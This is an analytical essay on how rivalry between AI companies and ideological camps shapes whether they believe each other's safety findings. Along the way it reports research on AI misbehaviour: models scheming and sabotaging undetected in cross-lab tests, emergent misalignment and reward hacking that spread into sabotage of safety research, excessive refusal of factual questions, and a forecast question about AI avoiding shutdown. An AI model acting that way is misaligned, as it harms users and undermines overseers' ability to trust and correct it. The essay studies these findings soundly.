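In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities.

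OpenAI's policy for Astra was narrower than the one Altman had mocked in April, though in both cases a company decided who could use a dangerous ability. OpenAI released the rest of the model widely and had it refuse advanced cyber requests, whereas Anthropic had held back all of Mythos Preview. Astra also came five months later and was more capable, so someone could consistently think that restrictions were premature for Mythos Preview and right for Astra. And Altman had said in April that very dangerous models would need different treatment.

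There is also no public evidence that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic. According to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had already treated a model as a "High" cyber risk in February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement. The Astra restrictions do show that OpenAI took this kind of danger seriously, which supports reading Altman's remarks as an attack on a competitor's publicity rather than as disbelief.

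Other competitors acted on the finding at once. Google and Microsoft, which sell rival AI models, both joined Project Glasswing, and they would have had little reason to join if they thought Mythos couldn't find flaws. However, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, so these competitors also gain from its success.

Nvidia's case is the most striking, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been one of Anthropic's harshest critics. He accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of believing that only Anthropic should build such powerful technology. Amodei strongly denied this in a podcast interview in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and would lose sales if governments restricted AI development or chip exports, and Amodei has argued for export limits. The quarrel was about motives and policy, and Nvidia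 still accepted access to Mythos nine months after the interview.

### Critics who think the warnings serve the companies

Most of the ideological objections are also about motive. The best known is that companies seek *regulatory capture*, meaning that they shape the rules to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing this through fear-mongering. Rules do tend to favour large companies. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends half.

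Amodei replied that Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California safety law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. That is a good answer about this law, since its costs fell on Anthropic and its largest competitors, but it doesn't show what Anthropic might support in future. Sacks had his own interests as a venture capitalist who invests in technology companies and as an official in an administration that opposed state AI regulation.

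In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to a worried senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring everyone with "dubious studies". He said they aimed to regulate open models, which anyone can download and modify, out of existence.

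He had a point about the evidence. Anthropic published few of the technical details that security specialists normally use to confirm an attack, so readers had to rely mainly on the company's word. The later tests of Mythos made the report more plausible by showing that a Claude model could carry out long attacks with little help, but they could not confirm what the hackers had done with an older model.

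LeCun also argues that language models, the technology behind chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't rebut a report about hacking, because a program can break into a network without human-level intelligence. His doubts about distant catastrophe may have affected how he read this narrower claim, as in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. But his employer had also released open models, and he has since founded a company to pursue a different kind of AI, so we can't separate ideological from commercial rivalry in his case.

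The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is harder to assign to a camp. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that companies exaggerate what they can do, often based on impressive demonstrations. The Mythos tests are open to this objection because nobody was defending the networks. But an attacker can tolerate unreliability better than a customer can. A model that succeeds three times in ten has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), although in practice the failures might alert the victim.

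Marcus supports regulation. He signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and he told the US Senate that the industry needed oversight. He can therefore doubt a company's claims about its model and still agree with it about policy, which suggests that his doubts don't simply follow from the policies he prefers. He does, however, have a reputation to protect as a critic of the industry, through his books and newsletter.

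Meredith Whittaker, president of the non-profit that runs the messaging app Signal, objects to the choice of subject. She makes the distraction argument, and adds that talk of future catastrophe lets a few large companies present themselves as the only ones able to manage the danger. Project Glasswing supports her case, because a private company decided which organisations could protect themselves first. But this argument depends on the finding being true, since it would hardly matter who had access to Mythos if it could not find serious flaws. Whittaker also has an institutional stake, because AI assistants that read people's messages would undermine the privacy that Signal offers.

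In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to the charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture. He first argues that experts with no company ties are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be a very foolish way to make money.

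The survey is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry, though people who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer. The leaders' earlier warnings are good evidence that they are sincere, but sincere people can still favour the answers they expect, as the social scientists in Borjas and Breznau's study seem to have done. A company whose founders have feared AI for years may check less carefully for mistakes in a result that confirms the fear. Alexander is not neutral either, as he helped to write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control.

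Of the four critics, only LeCun clearly rejected a specific result partly because of who had published it. The other objections are mostly about what the companies want or which dangers deserve attention, and a safety test can't settle those questions.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, the two companies agreed to run their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its filters so that the other could test the models themselves. They shared their findings with each other to avoid misunderstandings, then published them on the same day in August.

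*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers gave a version of Claude about 250 starting instructions. It played a user and put each model into invented situations, such as a financial firm that wanted help overcharging an elderly client. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, about 1,000 with 32 turns and another 250 with 80. This copy had no information about which model it was scoring unless the model revealed its identity.

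OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made up facts, or schemed against the people using them. The table gives the main findings from both halves. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini are OpenAI models, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are Claude models.

| What the test measured | Tester | Finding |
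|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than Claude; o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 |
| Excessive agreement with users | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble with it |
| Sabotage without getting caught | Anthropic | Claude succeeded more often, mostly because it coped better with the tasks |
| Protecting a secret password | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
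| Resisting tricks to bypass safeguards | OpenAI | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Accuracy on factual questions | OpenAI | Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Both companies reported findings favorable to their competitor. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as its own models overall, or better, where "aligned" means behaving as developers and users would want. OpenAI reported that Claude slightly outperformed o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the developer's instructions. OpenAI also found that errors by its automatic grader had made Claude look worse than o3 in one test of the safeguards, and reported that Claude did as well as o3 once it accounted for them.

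These findings went against each company's interest, so they deserve more weight than a report from either company that its own models were the safest. But the comparisons were imperfect. Bowman and colleagues ran most of their tests on software they had built for Claude, and they report that GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions also disadvantaged OpenAI's models, because the prompts came from people who had been looking for weaknesses in those models, so Claude's narrow lead over o3 on that test was to be expected. When Anthropic used a second automated tester, o3 no longer looked better than Claude at refusing harmful requests. Both companies warned readers against precise rankings.

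The companies may also have been polite for strategic reasons. Each knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, so a harsh or careless report would have invited one in return. The exercise therefore can't show how either company reads a competitor's work when the two aren't reviewing each other.

OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's results as outside confirmation that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were the stronger ones. It said that the criticisms mostly matched problems it was already working on, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5. OpenAI had little to lose by accepting the criticisms, because they applied to older models and GPT-5 had come out earlier in August. Bowman and colleagues said that OpenAI's tests had given them new evidence about Claude's weaknesses, and that their own later tests of Claude Opus 4.1 showed progress on misuse. It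 is unclear from either report whether the other company's findings caused any of these improvements.

Altman made his remarks about Mythos on a podcast in 2026, eight months after this exercise. In 2025, the people speaking for the two companies were mainly researchers who had worked through each other's data, rather than a chief executive. A company can evidently treat a competitor's work with respect in one setting and scorn in another, so there is good reason not to infer its researchers' beliefs from its executives' interviews.

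### Following up an outsider's finding

A follow-up study is better evidence than praise that a company believes a result, because repeating and extending the result takes more effort. A well-known example began in February 2025, when Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes praised enslaving humans. It gave bad answers about a fifth of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected.

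OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect in other settings, including training on bad health advice. The company had some reason to dismiss the finding as an artificial result from a small outside group, since it was embarrassing and concerned OpenAI's own model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training and identified a pattern linked to toxic characters in text. Strengthening the pattern made a model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

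In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a related effect in a more realistic setting. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also misbehaved in other ways afterward, including trying to sabotage safety research. An outside group's finding had led to substantial work at two competing companies within a year.

This finding was in some ways easy to accept. Betley and Evans's group did not sell a competing product, and a company that lets customers retrain its models needs to know what might go wrong. OpenAI's follow-up also found a cheap remedy. A finding that required a company to delay a release, like the earlier example of the $10 million fix, would be a harder test. Companies also choose which outside results to pursue, and nobody has a list of the ones they read but did not pursue.

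### A joint forecasting study on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, organised an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might destroy humanity. The "concerned" group were all specialists in the subject, while the sceptics were mostly *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records. According to the institute's full report, the project ran in April and May 2023 and followed a larger 2022 tournament that had revealed the disagreement. The institute published the results in 2024.

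The participants spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. The table shows how much the median member of each group changed their estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. In odds, both groups moved modestly. The concerned group updated as if it had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.75, and the sceptics as if they had seen evidence with a ratio of 1.2. A sceptic would need evidence with a ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12% to 20%.

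Such small changes could mean that each group discounted the other's arguments, or that there was little new evidence to discuss. The participants were debating theories and forecasts, and most had already heard the main arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute found that theoretical arguments generally did not persuade the sceptics, who said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real system.

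The participants therefore looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and shift their views the most. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. But each side has recorded how much the answer would change its view, so the result could be used to detect discounting in the way proposed earlier for adversarial collaborations.

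The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they were asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), based on an interview with Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the study, highlights this as one of the study's most thought-provoking results. Many sceptics evidently accepted that AI could be dangerous and disagreed with the concerned group mainly about how soon, so it is a mistake to call them deniers of AI risk.

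*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented the study in a journal as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The institute also checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Those who made better short-term predictions were not clearly more or less worried about catastrophe. Neither camp can therefore cite its forecasting record as a reason to discount the other.

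### Who works with and cites whom

Larger data sets avoid the bias towards newsworthy quarrels, but they contain less information about what people thought. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study, for example, found that safety and ethics researchers are further apart than chance would predict. A chain of at most five co-author links connects a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when the labels are randomly shuffled among the same people.

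Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes from one camp to the other, but the figure is still 52.9% when the camp labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, as in other fields, rather than because the camps are hostile to each other.

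Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that three-quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned AI ethics. Their language model classed 1.48% of ethics papers as openly confrontational, compared with 0.34% of safety papers, but that was only about 26 papers against six. Another 59 papers, from both camps, seriously tried to connect the two sets of concerns. The classification is uncertain because the researchers' own scores agreed only moderately with the model's until the researchers read its reasons and revised some of their judgements.

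About a third of the confrontational papers dealt with how to teach a model human preferences, often including whose values it would learn. None dealt with *robustness*, which is how well a system withstands attacks and unusual inputs, although a fifth of the papers that kept to their own field did. So when the camps disagree in print, they argue about values and priorities and largely do not dispute each other's technical measurements. An ethics researcher can say that loss of control is the wrong thing to worry about without rejecting a test of how easily a model can be hacked.

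No published count appears to show how often AI companies cite each other's safety work. The nearest figures count citations from all sources. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by Google DeepMind, each had far more citations for research on safety and reliability than the leading universities. Competitors evidently don't prevent a company's safety work from becoming influential, but the totals don't separate citations by competitors from those by academics or the company's own staff.

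*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are more insular in what they cite. If they mostly cite other company-funded papers, companies may be following their competitors' work more closely than work from universities. But a company that cited only itself would also look insular. It would be useful to count how often each company's safety papers cite its own work, each competitor's work and work from universities, adjusting for how much each has published on the subject.

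Citations also don't show whether anyone has checked the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is small enough that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone while proposing new rules that would require these checks. The measure is also harsh on papers with new results, which nobody has had time to replicate. *Emergent Misalignment* had no replication to cite when it appeared, four months before OpenAI reproduced its main effect.

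## Does commercial rivalry have the same effect as ideological rivalry?

In public quarrels between AI companies, the people involved often compete for customers and disagree about values at the same time, so these quarrels can't show whether the two kinds of rivalry have the same effect. A fair comparison needs groups that only compete, groups that only disagree, and the same measure for both. Cody Havard, who studies sports fans at the University of Memphis, has come closest with surveys of hostility towards rival teams, political parties and brands.

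### Hostility towards parties, teams and brands

*Rivalry and Group Behavior Among Consumers and Brands* (Havard, 2021) pooled 1,421 responses from eight studies. People rated 16 statements about a rival from 1 to 7, with a higher average meaning more hostility. The statements covered the rival's prestige, its supporters' behaviour, the pleasure of beating it, the pleasure of seeing it fail against someone else, and whether the person would ever support it.

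| Setting | Rivals | Share of responses | Average hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gaming | Online and console players | 6.7% | 4.78 |
| Politics | Democrats and Republicans | 22.7% | 4.75 |
| Sport | Opposing teams | 35.5% | 4.47 |
| Mobile phones | Apple and Samsung | 6.3% | 4.23 |
| Video streaming | Services such as Netflix and Prime Video | 2.6% | 4.10 |
| Games consoles | PlayStation and Xbox | 8.5% | 4.02 |
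| Theme parks | Disney and Universal | 5.7% | 4.01 |
| Science fiction | Star Wars and Star Trek | 8.2% | 3.73 |
| Comics | Marvel and DC | 3.9% | 3.53 |

Supporters of political parties scored 0.52 points higher on hostility than phone users, or about 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen party supporter would be more hostile than a randomly chosen phone user about 66% of the time. Two of the studies behind the ranking also found milder feelings among customers than among sports fans. *Are You Team Apple or Team Samsung?* found this for phones, and Havard, White and colleagues (2021) found it for consoles in *The Games We Play*.

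The exact order of the ranking is less reliable. Online gaming ranked first, although it has no obvious ideology, and its lead over politics was only 0.03 points. With about 95 gaming responses, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Havard reports the difference as statistically significant, but the test adjusted for gender and for how strongly people identified with their group, which may have changed the gap. Gaming's first place is also hard to reconcile with an earlier study. *Let's settle this on the (online) gridiron* (Havard, Fuller and Padhye, 2021) found that sports fans tended to view their rivals more negatively than gamers did.

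A direct comparison of politics and sport gave mixed results. In *Intense Group Behavior and Brand Negativity*, Havard (2023) reports a survey of 876 people that he conducted with Elizabeth Theiss-Morse. People who followed only politics took more pleasure in a rival's failures than people who followed only sport (5.05 against 4.02 out of 7). But the sports fans had a lower general opinion of their rival (3.41 against 3.80, where higher is more favorable). Some questions also differed between the groups. Sports fans said whether they would support a rival team against a third team, while party supporters said whether they would support the other party if it would help the country.

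These surveys are weak evidence of how AI companies treat each other. A phone user usually gains nothing when Apple outsells Samsung, but an Apple employee might. The chapter *They Said What?* also notes that people may choose between rival brands out of convenience rather than loyalty, so the low scores for brands may only show that many customers don't care. The surveys also didn't measure whether people believed what the rival said, and someone who enjoys Samsung's failures could still accept its battery tests.

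### Why some competitors become rivals

Competing for the same prize doesn't always produce strong feelings. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010), in *The Psychology of Rivalry*, reserve the word "rivalry" for a relationship that makes winning feel more important than the objective stakes justify. They studied American college basketball, where every team in a league competes for the same title but some pairs of teams care far more about beating each other than about beating other teams.

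They surveyed 421 student sportswriters at 73 universities and used the ratings of 362. Each writer rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly the local team saw each of the other teams in its league as a rival. Players and coaches at 11 universities gave very similar ratings (correlation 0.89).

The particular pair of teams accounted for 50.4% of the variation in the ratings. Writers at Oregon State, for example, gave the University of Oregon the maximum of 10, although they gave their opponents an average of 5.5 and Oregon received an average of only 5.25. Another 26.2% of the variation depended on which team the writers were rating, because successful teams attracted rivalry from everyone. Only 4.6% depended on which team's writers gave the rating, and the rest was disagreement between writers at the same university.

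Rivalry was stronger between teams that were close together, had similar records, had played each other often and had won about equally often. Being in the same state added about 2.4 points after allowing for distance. Recent results added little once Kilduff and colleagues accounted for the teams' long-term records. Some of this could reflect competing interests, since neighbouring universities may want the same players and fans. But a close contest from decades ago has little bearing on who wins the next title, so the importance of history suggests that competitors can hold a grudge after its original cause has gone.

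Commercial rivalry may have a similar effect. Kilduff and colleagues cite research showing that managers' ideas of their main competitors often reflect past market conditions. They also give the example of Boston Scientific, a medical device maker that overpaid to acquire Guidant, largely because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson.

In an LSE Business Review post about later research, Kilduff suggests that just reading a news article about a rival company might put people in a "win at all costs" frame of mind. If so, a competitor's name on a safety paper could affect an engineer's judgement even when the result makes no difference to her employer. However, that research was about unethical behaviour, not whether people believe a rival's findings.

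### Protecting an identity or an interest

Commercial competitors can dislike each other for reasons that have little to do with money, and ideological opponents can compete for grants, so it is more useful to ask what a reader protects by discounting a result. She may be protecting her *identity*, because accepting the result would mean admitting the other side was right about something central to her group, or an *interest*, because she or her employer would lose money, customers or influence if other people accepted it.

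| | If discounting protects an identity | If discounting protects an interest |
|---|---|---|
| When nobody is watching | It persists | It weakens |
| Contact with the rival's work | People avoid reading it | People read it and quietly use it |
| When market positions change | It continues | It fades once the interest has gone |

Most of the evidence about private judgement fits the identity account for ideological rivals. Javdani and Chang's economists reacted to names in a survey where they had nothing to gain, and Iyengar and Westwood's players gave less money to supporters of the other party even though their choices could not change any policy. But interests can also affect private judgements. In the art exhibition game, reviewers marked down competitors' pictures in private because a low score could increase their own earnings. A private rating is therefore a good test only if the rater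 can't benefit from it.

Commercial and ideological rivalry seem to differ in whether people look at their rivals' work. Most of the AI ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined never mentioned AI safety, which may mean that ethics researchers avoid safety work. By contrast, Menon and colleagues found that people who felt threatened by a rival at another company wanted to learn more from that rival. In the Mythos dispute, Google and Microsoft accepted access to the model from Anthropic, their competitor. This fits the interest account, but it doesn't show that either company had publicly discounted Anthropic's finding.

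There is less evidence about what happens when positions change. Havard and Theiss-Morse collected their data in May 2020, under a Republican president, and again in March 2021, under a Democratic one. Overall, responses did not differ significantly between the two dates. That fits the identity account, but the average may also have stayed the same because Democrats became less hostile while Republicans became more so.

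Within months of the purchase that ended the competition between the companies Fresh Choice and Zoopa, Fresh Choice's managers became less interested in Zoopa's ideas. If their attitude had come from an interest in resisting a competitor, they should have become more open to those ideas. Competitive behaviour can also outlast the reason for it. Kilduff and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Johnson and colleagues, in which people randomly assigned to compete kept competing after new rules made cooperation the better choice. So if a company keeps discounting a rival's results for a few months after a market changes, the reason could be habit rather than ideology.

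These findings make it plausible that ideological rivals avoid and disbelieve each other's work more, while commercial rivals study it closely and criticise it in public. But the contrast comes from different people doing different tasks, since the economists weren't judging competitors' products and the managers weren't deciding whether a scientific finding was true.

### OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals in both senses

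The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, the most prominent in AI, is hard to use as evidence for either account. Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI employees after clashing with Sam Altman over safety and other issues, according to *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The two companies now sell similar products to many of the same customers. If one dismisses the other's safety result, it could be defending its view of how to build AI safely, its sales, or both.

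Their relationship also has most of the features that made basketball teams rivals. Both companies are based in San Francisco, share a history, and repeatedly release competing models. They have become more evenly matched, too. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reports that OpenAI had about three times Anthropic's revenue as recently as 2025. By early March 2026, OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $25 billion a year and Anthropic about $19 billion.

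A dispute that week shows how hard it is to separate commercial from ideological motives. OpenAI had agreed to provide AI to the Pentagon after Anthropic failed to reach a similar deal. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments lies. Altman had recently called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest".

Amodei's memo to his employees may not show what he privately believed, because a chief executive has an interest in persuading staff that they work for the more responsible company. Anthropic had also just lost ground to OpenAI with an important customer. An honest disagreement about military AI, a grudge or a commercial motive could each have led him to write the same memo. The feud also didn't rule out cooperation, since the companies had tested each other's models the previous summer.

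The narrowing revenue gap is also inconclusive. If the companies became more hostile as Anthropic caught up, the reason could be commercial, since each had more customers to lose to the other. But it could also be personal, since Kilduff and colleagues found that evenly matched opponents feel more rivalry.

Researchers who change employer may provide a better test. When someone moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, her salary immediately depends on a different company, but her opinions about AI probably change more slowly. One could compare how she reviews, cites or publicly describes each company's safety results before and after the move. If she becomes more critical of OpenAI's results as soon as she leaves, her new financial interest may be responsible. If her judgements stay the same, they probably reflect her outlook.

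People usually choose to move between companies, often because they have changed their minds. Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI before he left for Anthropic in 2024. Goldman quotes his complaint that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If someone in his position later gave OpenAI's results less weight, we couldn't tell whether the cause was his new employer, his reasons for leaving, or what he had seen inside the company. People who leave may also keep shares in their former employer, which would give them an interest in both companies.

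Moves that people didn't choose would be more informative. If one AI company bought another, for example, a researcher at the acquired company would have new colleagues and new competitors. A study could compare her judgements with those of similar researchers whose employers hadn't changed. Even then, she might learn things about her new colleagues' work that justified changing her opinion.

### An experiment to separate the two

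An experimenter could avoid many of these problems by changing the name on a paper instead of waiting for people to change jobs. Suppose the paper reports that a new monitoring tool can detect when a model is deceiving its users. The experimenter prepares a rigorous version, based on thousands of conversations with proper comparison tests, and a weak version, based on a few dozen conversations without them. Other specialists check that the rigorous version is better.

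Researchers at AI companies then read one version, which the experimenter randomly credits to one of four sources:

- the reader's own group
- a commercial competitor with a similar outlook on AI risk
- a group with the opposite outlook that doesn't compete with the reader's employer
- no one

The named sources should be similarly prestigious, and the experimenter should ask other researchers beforehand whether the sources' outlooks are similar or opposed. For staff at a company that worries about catastrophic risk, the third source might be a university group that considers such worries a distraction. An unpublished paper written jointly by researchers from all three groups would make each label true, as in the adapted scholarship task.

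Half the readers give their ratings in private. The others know that their colleagues and employer will see their answers. Everyone estimates the probability that an independent team would get the same result, and the experimenter later arranges that test. Both groups earn money for accuracy, so the only difference between them is the audience. A suitable payment rule is

payment = $100 × [1 − (outcome − estimate)²]

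The outcome is 1 if the independent team gets the same result and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the team will get the same result. If she says 70%, she will earn $79 on average. If she says 40%, she will earn $70 on average. She has no reason to give up the $9 when her answer is private, because it can't hurt the competitor, but when it is public she may think supporting her employer is worth more than $9.

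The experimenter should also record whether people open the full paper after seeing its title and source, and whether they later recommend that their team try the tool. These records would show whether people avoid a rival's work or quietly use it, which a rating alone can't show.

| Pattern in the ratings | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lower for the opposite outlook than for no name, in private and in public; no penalty for the competitor | Readers are protecting an identity |
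| Lower for the competitor in public only | Readers are protecting an interest and believe more than they admit |
| Lower for the competitor in private as well | Company loyalty, wishful thinking or honest doubt |
| Equally low for the competitor and the opposite outlook, in private and in public | The two kinds of rivalry have similar effects on belief |
| Higher for the reader's own group; no penalty for either rival | Readers favour their own side but don't discount rivals |

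Comparing the two levels of quality would show whether readers apply a fixed penalty to a rival's work or stop giving the rival credit for better work. It could also help identify the motive, because someone protecting an interest has most reason to attack a strong paper, which others are more likely to believe. A penalty that grew with quality in public but not in private would suggest a strategic attack rather than disbelief.

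Readers might still distrust a result for honest reasons rather than out of rivalry. Anyone might be wary of a company that has something to sell, as the doctors in Kesselheim's study were, or reasonably doubt a group with little experience of this kind of test. The experimenter should therefore also test researchers who don't compete with the company and belong to neither camp, and compare all the readers' estimates of each group's reliability with that group's record.

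The study would need about 250 readers for each name, or 1,000 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two names. To have the same chance of detecting a penalty that is 0.25 standard deviations larger in public than in private, it would need about 500 for each name in each setting, or 4,000 altogether. That may be more AI safety researchers than would agree to take part, so each person would probably have to judge several papers.

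How the penalties in earlier studies compare depends on each study's baseline. The economists' penalty for less mainstream names and the doctors' penalty for company funding look almost equal, at about 0.2 standard deviations each. But Javdani and Chang compared less mainstream names with mainstream ones, whereas Kesselheim and colleagues compared company funding with no mention of funding. Compared with no name, the less mainstream names *raised* economists' agreement. The doctors also weren't the companies' competitors, and prescribing a drug is a different decision from agreeing with an opinion about economics. Statistical conversion can't remove these differences. The four-source experiment would avoid them by having the same kind of reader judge the same paper under every name.
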